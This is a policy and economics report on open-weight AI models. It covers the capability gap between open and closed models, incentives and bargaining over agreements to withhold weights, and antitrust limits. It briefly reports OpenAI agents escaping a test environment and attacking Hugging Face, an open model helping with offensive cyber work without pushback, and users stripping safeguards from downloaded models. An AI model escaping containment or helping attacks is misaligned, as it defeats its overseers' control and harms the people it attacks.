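# Open weights as principle and as business tactic, and what each means for agreements between AI developers

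## What it means to publish a model's weights

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means repeatedly feeding it text, measuring how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusting the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba published in July 2025, has 235 billion weights, according to the model database of Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress. Training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, according to the same database. The result of training is a file that can be copied simply by downloading it.

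Most people use AI through a website or through software that sends requests to a developer's server, so they never hold the model's weights. A closed model is one that people can reach only in this way, through a service run by its developer or a partner. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says and whether or not the developer also publishes data and code. A frontier model, open or closed, is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

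### What a downloaded model allows

The UK's AI Security Institute, which works mainly on AI risks, lists several advantages of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can host an open-weight model privately, so that no data goes back to the provider. They can adapt it to a specific task, they pay only for the computing, and the provider cannot change or retire their copy. Some safety research also needs the weights, because it studies what happens inside the model.

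Companies already use these freedoms. Ramp and EY tune Nvidia's open models for financial documents, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports the online bank Revolut's claim that its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models. In AISI's own tests, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

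Someone running a downloaded model also needs no account that a provider could refuse or suspend. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for others to download. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* recounts that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j told Cybernews that it did so because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models.

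### Degrees of release

There are several levels of access between a secret model and a fully public one. Epoch AI's database sorts models by how outsiders can access them, and its categories are a convenient way to order these levels.

| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Read about the results | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician (2026) |
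| A hosted service only | Use the model by hand | Inflection-1 (2023) |
| An interface for software (API) | Build products on the model, on the developer's terms | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026) |
| Weights, for non-commercial use | Run and modify the model, but not lawfully for profit | Meta's OPT-175B (2022) |
| Weights, with some uses restricted | Run, modify and often sell, within the licence | Meta's Llama 2-70B (2023) |
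| Weights, unrestricted | Run, modify and sell | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) |

Some developers also limit API access to chosen customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large American firms access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI offers its strongest cybersecurity models only through a similar programme.

The bottom three rows differ much more in their legal terms than in what people can do with the weights. A licence binds only people who obey it or whom a court can reach, and anyone else can use the file regardless of its terms. All three therefore count as open-weight in this report.

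The level above the last row is a release of the weights, source code and full training data. Cybernews reserves the name "open source" for this and notes that developers of the more common open-weight models keep the training data and training code secret. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. Open source AI roughly means a release with the rights and materials needed to use, study, modify and share the model, but people dispute whether those materials must include the training data.

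### Why nobody can take a release back

The developer of a closed model can quickly repair faults, watch for abuse, add filters, ban accounts or switch the model off, because every request passes through machines it controls. AISI argues that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. People copy and share the file, and they run it on private systems where nobody monitors them. The developer can publish an improved version but cannot make anyone install it. Businesses value being able to keep a model they have downloaded, but this permanence also prevents a recall.

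Safeguards inside the model offer little more protection. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training easily. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to manipulative prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that users who host such a model themselves can still circumvent its safeguards. Some models hardly need their safeguards removed. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber work without pushback when the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested it.

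Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but this matters little if the model is weak, because permanent copies of it do little harm. If the model has dangerous abilities, wrongly publishing it is worse than wrongly withholding it, because the developer can still publish later but cannot withdraw copies that others already have. This is the main argument for delay, even among people who expect most releases to turn out well. Irreversibility also means that no agreement can recall models already in circulation.

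### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are months behind the best closed ones, and the number depends on how one measures the gap. Withholding the best closed model would protect nobody if there were no gap, and few people would worry about open models if the gap were ten years.

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months. It works with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and asked how far back one must go to find a day when the best model in the world was not significantly better:

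```
lag(t) = t − s, where s is the latest date on which
P(best open model of day t outscores best model of day s) ≥ 0.05
```

Epoch AI estimates the probability by resampling. It redraws its set of benchmark scores at random many times, recomputes the index each time, and counts the open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the draws. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so under this generous rule it can count as matching closed models with higher central scores. If the open model's central score has to be strictly higher, the average lag grows from four months to six.

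The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models and because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune harder for the public tests.

In July 2026 AISI measured a narrower ability, carrying out cyberattacks, and found a lag of four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded novices to problems for specialists with ten years' experience, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step without help. The one that the institute describes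 in detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute treats this second comparison as weaker evidence, since it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it handles long tasks poorly. The gap had narrowed since 2025, when the institute's internal tests showed a lag of six to ten months.

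It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models has kept narrowing. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in the joint British and American test. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* placed the newer GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. A November test by the evaluation company Vals suggests that the gap is narrowing, but it covered only two simulated break-ins, which is weak evidence of a trend. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on the results, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives across the two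 and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. On the harder one, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21.

The most recent general figure for how far open models trail closed ones dates from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. At launch, Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, which doesn't look like a steady trend in either direction.

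Other estimates are higher. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the American government's overall estimate of eight months for a model that the British institute placed five months behind on short cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could reach nine months, because Chinese laboratories are losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models, from which they are widely believed to learn. Three to eight months is a fair range for 2026. These figures exclude any models that the closed laboratories have built but not released.

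### What an agreement would ask for

A coordination agreement is an understanding between developers to limit, delay or set conditions on the release of models. Developers might agree not to publish the weights of models above a stated level of dangerous ability, to wait a fixed number of months after a comparable closed model appears, or to let outsiders test a model before its release.

Delay helps only if somebody uses the time. The evidence so far comes from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to 13 large firms so that they could find flaws in their own software. A study reported by Mediafax compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access, and found that the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws. The gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic had also chosen the participants, so the smaller figure is safer to rely on.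 Once a flaw is found, users still need to receive the fix before attackers can exploit it. In October 2026, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

An agreement to delay publishing model weights keeps an ability from the public only until any one developer publishes a model that has it. Suppose several developers would have published such a model this March but agree to wait a year. If an outsider publishes an equally capable model in June, the agreement has delayed public access by three months instead of twelve.

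In Raschka's December figures, the best open model was Chinese and 93 days behind the frontier. That lag would have stayed the same if every American developer had stopped publishing weights. If every Chinese developer had stopped instead, it would have risen to at most 177 days. Moonshot's withdrawal alone would have increased the lag by less than that if another Chinese laboratory had a model nearly as good. A partial agreement can still delay open models by some weeks or months, but its members give up all the benefits of publishing their own.

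Publishing weights attracts customers. Nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies plan to use more of the cheaper open-weight models over the next year, according to a Capgemini survey cited by Cybernews. If most developers stop publishing, that demand goes to those who continue, and each of them gains more as fewer remain. Each member of an agreement to stop publishing therefore has reason to doubt that the others will keep to it. A breach would be easy to detect, since nobody can publish weights in secret, but impossible to undo.

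The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but The Next Web notes that it reportedly does not cover open models yet.

### Principled and contingent commitments

A developer's reason for publishing its models determines what could bring it into an agreement. A principled commitment to openness holds even when it costs the developer money. For example, a university laboratory might publish every model it trains because it thinks other scientists must be able to check its work, and turn down a company's offer for exclusive rights. A contingent commitment lasts only as long as it serves the developer's commercial interest. An unknown start-up might give away its first models to win users, then put the next ones behind a paid service once it has them.

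As long as openness benefits them, the laboratory and the start-up behave alike, and their public statements may sound alike. Their motives can be told apart only when publishing starts to put them at a disadvantage, so changes of course are better evidence of those motives than mission statements are.

Most developers have mixed motives, which makes their release records hard to interpret. Epoch AI's database lists both open-weight models and stronger closed ones from Alibaba, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on the index, two days before it released GPT-5, which scores 150.0, as a closed model. A company might do this because it cares only about revenue, or because it believes in openness but fears what strangers would do with its best model.

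Mixed motives make an agreement harder for the other parties to negotiate. A company that publishes weights only for business reasons has a reservation price, the least it would accept in exchange for not publishing, and the other parties can try to find out what it is. A company that publishes on principle may refuse any amount of money, though evidence of serious harm might still change its mind. A company with both motives can keep publishing out of conviction after its business reason is gone, or it can cite its convictions to raise its price.

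## What a developer would need in order to stop publishing

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up much of what it could charge for a closed service, but it gets other things in return. It may sell more of its complements, the products that people buy more of when models are cheap. It may find it easier to hire researchers, and it may gain a reputation that helps the rest of its business. A developer with a purely contingent commitment publishes when these gains exceed the income from a closed service, and the difference is its reservation price:

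```
reservation price = gains from openness − income from a closed service
```

Suppose that publishing its weights earns a developer $150 million a year and a closed service would earn it $100 million. The developer publishes, but would stop for any payment above $50 million a year. If the income from a closed service later rises to $200 million, the developer will stop without being paid. The figures here and in the worked examples below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

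Economists disagree about what a developer gains by publishing a model. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) assumes that a developer that publishes a general-purpose model gets only reputation, worth a fixed fraction of the model's performance. If the developer keeps the model closed, it bargains with a specialist company over the profits from adapting it. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, adds the free work of outsiders, who improve a published model in ways that its developer can build into its own products.

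Habibi found some evidence of this free work. After Meta released its LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, coding activity on GitHub rose by 40–140% among about 6,400 language-model researchers outside Meta, relative to about 4,800 programmers in other fields. The estimate depends on the method and the period, and activity was already rising somewhat before the release. Only academics clearly increased their contributions to public projects, the work Meta could most easily reuse.

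Habibi also compared 86 models and found that developers tend to close models that are well ahead of their open rivals. A model that scored 10 points higher than the best open model on MMLU, a general knowledge test marked out of 100, was 10–11 percentage points less likely to be released openly. This is a correlation, but it fits the bargaining model, since customers will pay more for a closed service when no free model is nearly as good. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely to publish than other companies with a similar lead. Habibi attributes this to their many other products, which a better model would improve. His theory also implies that a company with a very large share of such products would publish less, because outsiders could add little to what its own staff do.

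### Adding principle to the sum

A developer may also value openness for its own sake. The simplest way to represent this is to add a finite amount to its gains from publishing. If the developer in the example would give up $40 million a year to keep publishing, its price rises from $50 million to $90 million. If closed income then rises to $200 million, it closes anyway, because 150 + 40 is less than 200. A developer that valued openness at $80 million would keep publishing, even though closing would earn it $50 million more, but someone could pay it a little over $30 million to stop.

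Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for a laboratory that cares about both profit and harm:

```
U(r) = π(r) − χ J(r)
```

Here r is the release policy, π is the profit it brings, J is the harm it causes (with later harm counting for less), and χ is the share of that harm that the laboratory treats as its own cost. Commey uses the formula to describe private incentives in general, but it also shows how evidence can change a principled developer's mind. Suppose that χ is 0.5 and the developer believes that publishing prevents harm worth 80, for instance by helping people defend their software. This belief adds 40 to its price for stopping. If new evidence convinces it that publishing causes harm worth 160, the new belief subtracts 80 instead, the price falls from 90 to −30, and the developer stops without payment. A developer with a χ of zero would ignore the same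 evidence unless the harm threatened its profits through lawsuits, lost customers or regulation.

Evidence that a model is dangerous may not persuade a developer to stop publishing if the developer thinks attackers would soon get an equivalent model elsewhere. Such a developer would also want to know whom withholding the model would delay, and for how long. Commey models these delays. In his baseline, well-resourced attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one. Immediate release would extend access to a larger share of defenders than of well-resourced attackers, but it would also reach nearly all casual wrongdoers, who have few other ways to get such a model. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and he doesn't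 conclude that release is generally better.

Other principles can't be weighed against money. A developer with an absolute commitment to publishing will publish however much it could earn by not publishing, so its reservation price is effectively infinite. Psychologists have studied such refusals in experiments. Another developer may be committed to publishing only below a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. It might refuse any payment to withhold a weak model, yet withhold a dangerous one without being paid.

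### What each developer would accept

Besides offering money, another party could ask the developer to delay releasing its weights instead of withholding them permanently, promise to withhold its own models in return, or present evidence of harm.

| The developer's commitment | Payment | A delay | Reciprocity | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent | Accepts anything above its price | Accepts if the payment covers lost profit | Accepts if closed income rises enough | Moves it only if the harm would cost it money |
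| Principle with a finite weight | Accepts, at a higher price | Accepts, often more readily than permanent withholding | Helps if it raises profits or reduces harm | Lowers its price, perhaps below zero |
| Absolute constraint | Refuses | May accept if its rule allows late publication | Refuses | Refuses, unless it gives up the rule |
| Constraint that lapses above a threshold | Refuses below the threshold, needs none above it | May accept while tests run | Needs none above the threshold | Stops if the model crosses the threshold |

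A contingent developer may ask as much to delay publication as to withhold the weights permanently, because a new model attracts most attention while it is close to the frontier. If gains and closed income both arrived evenly over the year, a three-month delay would cost the developer in the first example a quarter of 50, or 12.5. But suppose that 90 of its 150 in gains from openness depends on publishing in the first three months. After a three-month delay, publishing would bring in only the remaining 60, while staying closed for the other nine months would bring in 75, so the developer would rather never publish. It therefore asks for the full 50 to accept the delay. A developer that publishes on principle might accept less in this case, because a late release still lets other people study and modify the model.

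A reciprocal agreement to stop appeals to a developer that publishes weights mainly because its rivals publish theirs. Anthropic has made a similar conditional offer about development, though not about weights. Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead contrasts this with the 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. An agreement about weights would at least be easier to check than one about training.

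### The holdout problem

In a hypothetical market, three developers share the demand for open models equally. That demand is worth 450 in total, or 150 to each, and a buyer wants all three to stop publishing. As each one stops, its users move to the remaining publishers. A closed service also becomes somewhat more profitable as free competition disappears.

| Developers still publishing | Gains from openness for each | Closed income if one of them stops | Price of the next to stop |
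|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 225 | 120 | 105 |
| 1 | 450 | 160 | 290 |

Buying out the three developers one at a time costs 445, though the buyer might have expected to pay 150, or 50 each. Most of the 445 goes to the last developer to sign. Each developer therefore wants to be last, which can stop the negotiations before anyone has signed.

The buyer could instead offer a contract that takes effect only if all three developers sign. If one refuses, all three keep publishing and it earns 150, whereas it would earn 160 if all three stopped. In principle, then, all three should sign without being paid. But each can block the agreement, so each may demand a large share of the buyer's gain from it. Once all three have stopped, each could also earn 450 by breaking the agreement and publishing alone. If the contract had no penalties for this, the buyer would have to pay each developer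 290, or 870 in total, to remove the temptation.

A clause that frees the others to publish after a breach makes the agreement cheaper to sustain. If they respond within three months, the developer that cheats earns at an annual rate of 450 for one quarter and 150 for the rest of the year, a total of 225. A developer that stays closed earns 160, so a payment of 65 would match this. Unfortunately, the clause deters a breach by threatening more publication, which the agreement exists to prevent.

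The severity of the holdout problem depends on where the users go. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace move with their relative prices and capabilities, so at least some customers switch between the two. If nearly all of them would pay for a closed service once only one open model remained, the last publisher might earn more than 450 by closing, and it would then stop without being paid to. Habibi's result about leads would suggest this, since the last publisher has no open rival close behind it. The problem is worst when users need their own copy of the weights, for privacy or modification, and so cannot accept a closed service.

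Paying developers not to publish can also increase the number of developers. A company that would never have released a competitive model might train one, or credibly threaten to, in order to get paid. Contracts with today's developers would not bind that company.

### Why a deal with a contingent developer may not last

Suppose the buyer pays the original developer 60 a year for three years, which is above its price of 50. In the second year the developer's chip business grows, and free models would now help it sell an extra 100 worth of chips. Its gains from openness rise to 250 and its price to 150, so it does better by giving up the 60 and publishing. The buyer has paid for a year of restraint and cannot undo the release that follows. If closed income had risen to 200 instead, the buyer would be paying the developer not to publish when it would have stayed closed anyway.

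Falling behind can change a developer's incentives in a similar way. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a two-period game in which openness raises a developer's profit now but can cause it to lose the lead later. A developer that can still win the second period has reason to limit its openness, while one that will lose regardless chooses maximum openness, a strategy the paper calls "harvest". If real developers reason like this, an agreement signed by a market leader is most likely to fail when the leader stops expecting to stay ahead.

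The buyer can protect itself by paying at the end of each period and demanding a penalty for publication. In the chip example, a penalty above 90 would keep the developer in the deal, since publishing is worth 90 more to it than the annual payment. But the buyer has to guess in advance how much the developer's incentives might change, and a court must be willing to enforce the penalty. A developer that sincerely intends to withhold models above a capability threshold is a more reliable partner, because its reason for withholding them does not depend on chip sales.

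### How to infer a motive

Outsiders can judge a developer's motives by asking how likely each of its actions would be under each explanation. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is as likely to be publishing weights on principle as it is to be doing so as a business tactic. Releases made while openness benefits the business should not change this judgement, since a developer with either motive would make them.

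Now the income from keeping models closed doubles, and publishing starts to lose money. The observer thinks a principled developer would have an 80% chance of continuing to publish, and a contingent one would have a 10% chance, perhaps because it expects the market to turn again. If the developer continues, the odds that it is principled become eight to one, or about 89%. If it stops, the probability that it is principled falls to about 18%. It isn't zero because a principled developer may run out of money or come to believe its new model is too dangerous.

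Losing money by publishing is evidence of principle only if the developer gets nothing back for it. Habibi notes from earlier research on open source that companies can publish software to show off their technical skill or to set a standard. A company may also accept a small loss to look principled. Even a company that doesn't believe in openness has a business reason to keep publishing if its researchers would resign over a decision to stop. A large loss over several years, with no obvious customers or recruits to win, is much harder to explain as marketing.

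An exception to open publication is more credible if the developer announced it before it became useful to the business. If a company says in 2024 that it will withhold any model able to break into a well-defended network without help, and then withholds a 2026 model that can, the decision fits its stated principle. If it first mentions the danger in the month when its paid service becomes profitable, either principle or business interest could explain the decision. A promise to publish "responsibly" doesn't help, since it is compatible with any later decision.

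Even all this evidence may not show whether a developer publishes from conviction or for profit. Suppose one developer earns 50 more by publishing and has no convictions about openness, while another loses 40 by publishing but values openness at 90. Each would need to be paid 50 to stop, and both would stop if income from closed models rose by 100. Telling them apart requires an independent estimate of how publishing affects their profits, and outsiders rarely have good figures for recruitment or reputation. The distinction hardly matters to a party that wants to pay developers to stop, as long as the price is the same, but it matters a great deal to one that hopes to persuade them with evidence, because perhaps only the developer with convictions would respond.

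### Closed laboratories that call for limits on open rivals

The same uncertainty applies to companies that want others to publish less. A closed laboratory earns more if its customers lose a cheap alternative, so it would benefit from limits on open models whether or not those models are dangerous. Habibi's theory implies that a company well ahead of its open rivals may gain by making the open ecosystem less efficient, and he connects this to large technology companies' calls to regulate open releases.

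Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* sets out the charge of self-interest against OpenAI and Anthropic as it stood in autumn 2026. Both companies had warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models while such models were undercutting them on price. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of their requests for slower development "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both critics also said the companies' safety concerns were probably genuine.

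The companies have made some real sacrifices. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access without waiting for its competitors, and that OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. These decisions are evidence that the companies take the dangers of their own models seriously. They are weaker evidence of the companies' stance on open models, since neither decision required a company to give up the advantage it would gain from limits on its rivals.

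A better test is whether a laboratory would accept the same capability threshold for its own products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something close to this, in which a model that reaches a given level of ability would need certain safety certifications before further development or deployment. Such a rule would apply to closed laboratories too, but it could still exclude open models in practice if the certifications required monitoring or the ability to withdraw access, because nobody can do either with downloaded weights. A laboratory could answer the suspicion that it wants this outcome by saying in advance which open releases it would accept, and by keeping to that position when it lost customers to one of them.

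A laboratory's conflict of interest is a reason to check its evidence independently, not to assume the evidence is false. The British government's cyber tests, for instance, do not depend on whether Anthropic would profit from the results.

### The antitrust obstacle

Closed laboratories are the natural buyers in the bargaining model. Suppose one would earn 80 more if an open rival stopped publishing, and the rival would stop for 50 or more. The laboratory could pay the rival 60, and both companies would be better off while their customers paid more. They would have the same reason to make this deal even if the open model were harmless. Competition law exists largely to prevent such arrangements.

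In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm to it. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that agreements between competitors to restrict output are usually illegal per se, and that output restrictions include limits on a product's availability. The paper discusses pauses in development, but an agreement to withhold weights would plausibly count as an output restriction too, even if the developers kept selling access to their models.

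The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead works through four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

- A developer that stops on its own, under public pressure, runs little risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
- Developers that sign a contract to pause run a considerable risk of per se treatment.
- Developers could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor and promise to pause when any of them fails a safety test. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure would still reduce another's output.
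- If a law requires the pause, developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

A good motive may not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, which fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also be the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

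Some American officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was sufficient but offered to meet laboratories with specific concerns. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most of the antitrust experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

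These sceptics are mostly thinking of cooperation on safety, much of which is probably already lawful. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg). But those talks did not appear to cover a general slowdown, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would require government mediation or antitrust waivers. Senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). According to Asianet Newsable, the proposal by Jim Banks and Adam Schiff covers only the sharing of information about threats such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. It would not let one developer pay another to withhold a model.

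A developer with a sincere threshold can stop publishing alone, with little legal risk. A developer that would stop only in return for money or its rivals' doing the same needs an agreement, and an agreement with rivals carries the most legal risk. A government could avoid the problem by requiring developers to withhold certain models. It might also pay them itself, but if competitors used it to arrange a bargain with each other, it could face the same objections as the shared auditor.

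### What the model predicts

Several of this model's predictions can be tested against Meta's changes of course in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss release, and older cases from software and science.

- A contingent developer closes when a closed service becomes more profitable, even if nobody pays it or shows it new evidence of harm. It publishes again if the balance reverses. A long period of costly publishing, with no commercial benefit in sight, would count against this reading.
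- Developers with a clear lead over open rivals keep their best models closed and publish weaker ones. Developers that are behind publish more of their best work.
- People with an absolute commitment refuse money but may accept a delay. If a large enough payment wins them over, their principle had a finite weight.
- A developer with a sincere threshold withholds at the level that it named in advance, including when publishing would be profitable. If it raises the threshold each time a profitable model reaches it, the commitment was contingent.
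- When one publisher leaves, the others gain users and ask for more to stop. If those users mostly move to closed services instead, the holdout problem is smaller than the worked example suggests.

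## Free models as a way to sell something else

A company that doesn't care about openness can still have a lasting reason to publish its models if it sells something people need to use them. Economists call two products complements when people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol, and substitutes when people buy one instead of the other, like beef and chicken. A free model is a substitute for a paid model and a complement to the chips, cloud services and technical help used to run it.

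When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of its complements. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), the former Microsoft product manager Joel Spolsky gives the example of cheap flights to Miami, which increase demand for hotel rooms there, so hotel owners want flights to be as cheap as possible. Spolsky concludes that smart companies try to turn their complements into commodities, goods so alike that their sellers can compete only on price. The essay *Laws of Tech* suggests that he probably got the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

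Microsoft licensed its operating system to every PC maker that wanted it. Competition among the PC makers made PCs cheap, and every PC needed an operating system. IBM paid programmers to write free business software because it sold consulting to the companies that used such software. Mark Zuckerberg made a related argument in a 2024 letter for Meta, which makes its money from advertising.

Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, set out two conditions under which a company gains by publishing code it could have sold. The release must raise its profit on another product, and the increase must exceed the profit it would have made by selling the code. A company that is too small to compete in selling the code, or has fallen far behind, meets the second condition most easily because it has little profit to give up.

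Meeting both conditions doesn't prove that profit was the motive. Spolsky explains Netscape's release of its browser code as a way to make browsers a commodity, but he admits that the company's managers may not have planned this. They may just have accepted an idea from their programmers that happened to suit the business.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 businesses are each considering an AI project that needs one model licence and one set of chips. The projects' values are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, and a business goes ahead if its project is worth more than the combined price of the licence and chips. A chip company charges $40,000 for each set, of which $30,000 is profit.

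At first another company sells the only model, for $30,000 per licence. A project costs $70,000 in total, so 300 businesses go ahead. The chip company could train an equally good model for $5 million. Suppose that if it sold this model, competition would bring both companies' prices down to $20,000 and they would share the customers equally. If it gave the model away instead, everyone would use it.

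| What the chip company does | Projects | Profit on chips | Licence income | Training cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains no model | 300 | $9m | 0 | 0 | $9m |
| Sells its model | 400 | $12m | $4m | $5m | $11m |
| Gives its model away | 600 | $18m | 0 | $5m | $13m |

Giving the model away is the chip company's best choice, because the company gives up $4 million in licence income but makes $6 million more on chips. The other model company loses all its customers. The example leaves out smaller gains from openness, such as easier recruitment, and assumes that the chip company has no competitors.

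### Nvidia and its chips

Nvidia has more than half of the market for the graphics chips that run AI data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). It also publishes open models, including the Nemotron family, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says it has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face (Huang, 2026, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). *Open-Source Speed Demon* reports that Nvidia plans to invest $26 billion over five years in developing open-weight models. The company sells its chips and keeps control of CUDA, the software that lets AI programs run on them.

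The Daily Upside's *Nvidia makes its latest show of support for open source AI* explains the strategy in terms of complements. A business that pays nothing for a model has more money left for hardware. Free models also deprive OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of revenue they could spend on designing their own chips.

Lerner and Tirole expected corporate support for free software to stay limited, because one company pays for the software while everyone who sells a complement to it benefits. The beneficiaries can solve this by forming a consortium to share the cost. The problem is smaller for Nvidia because, given its market share, it probably makes most of the additional chip sales itself. Nvidia has also founded something like a consortium, the Nemotron Coalition. According to Reporter.gr's *Nvidia*, it shares data, expertise and computing power there with other developers of open models, including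 the French company Mistral.

Nvidia pays for its own models even though Chinese companies already publish good ones. NVIDIA's *Open Secret* credits Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 with helping to improve Nemotron. But *Open-Source Speed Demon* notes that Chinese developers are also building alternatives to Nvidia's chips and to CUDA, and that DeepSeek has reportedly trained a model entirely on Huawei's chips. A free model that runs best on Huawei's chips increases demand for them. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open source AI gap* points out that Nvidia optimises its own models for its own hardware, which keeps their users in its ecosystem.

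Spolsky describes how Sun did the opposite. It sold computers but promoted Java, a system that let the same program run on any manufacturer's machine. This made Sun's own computers easier to replace.

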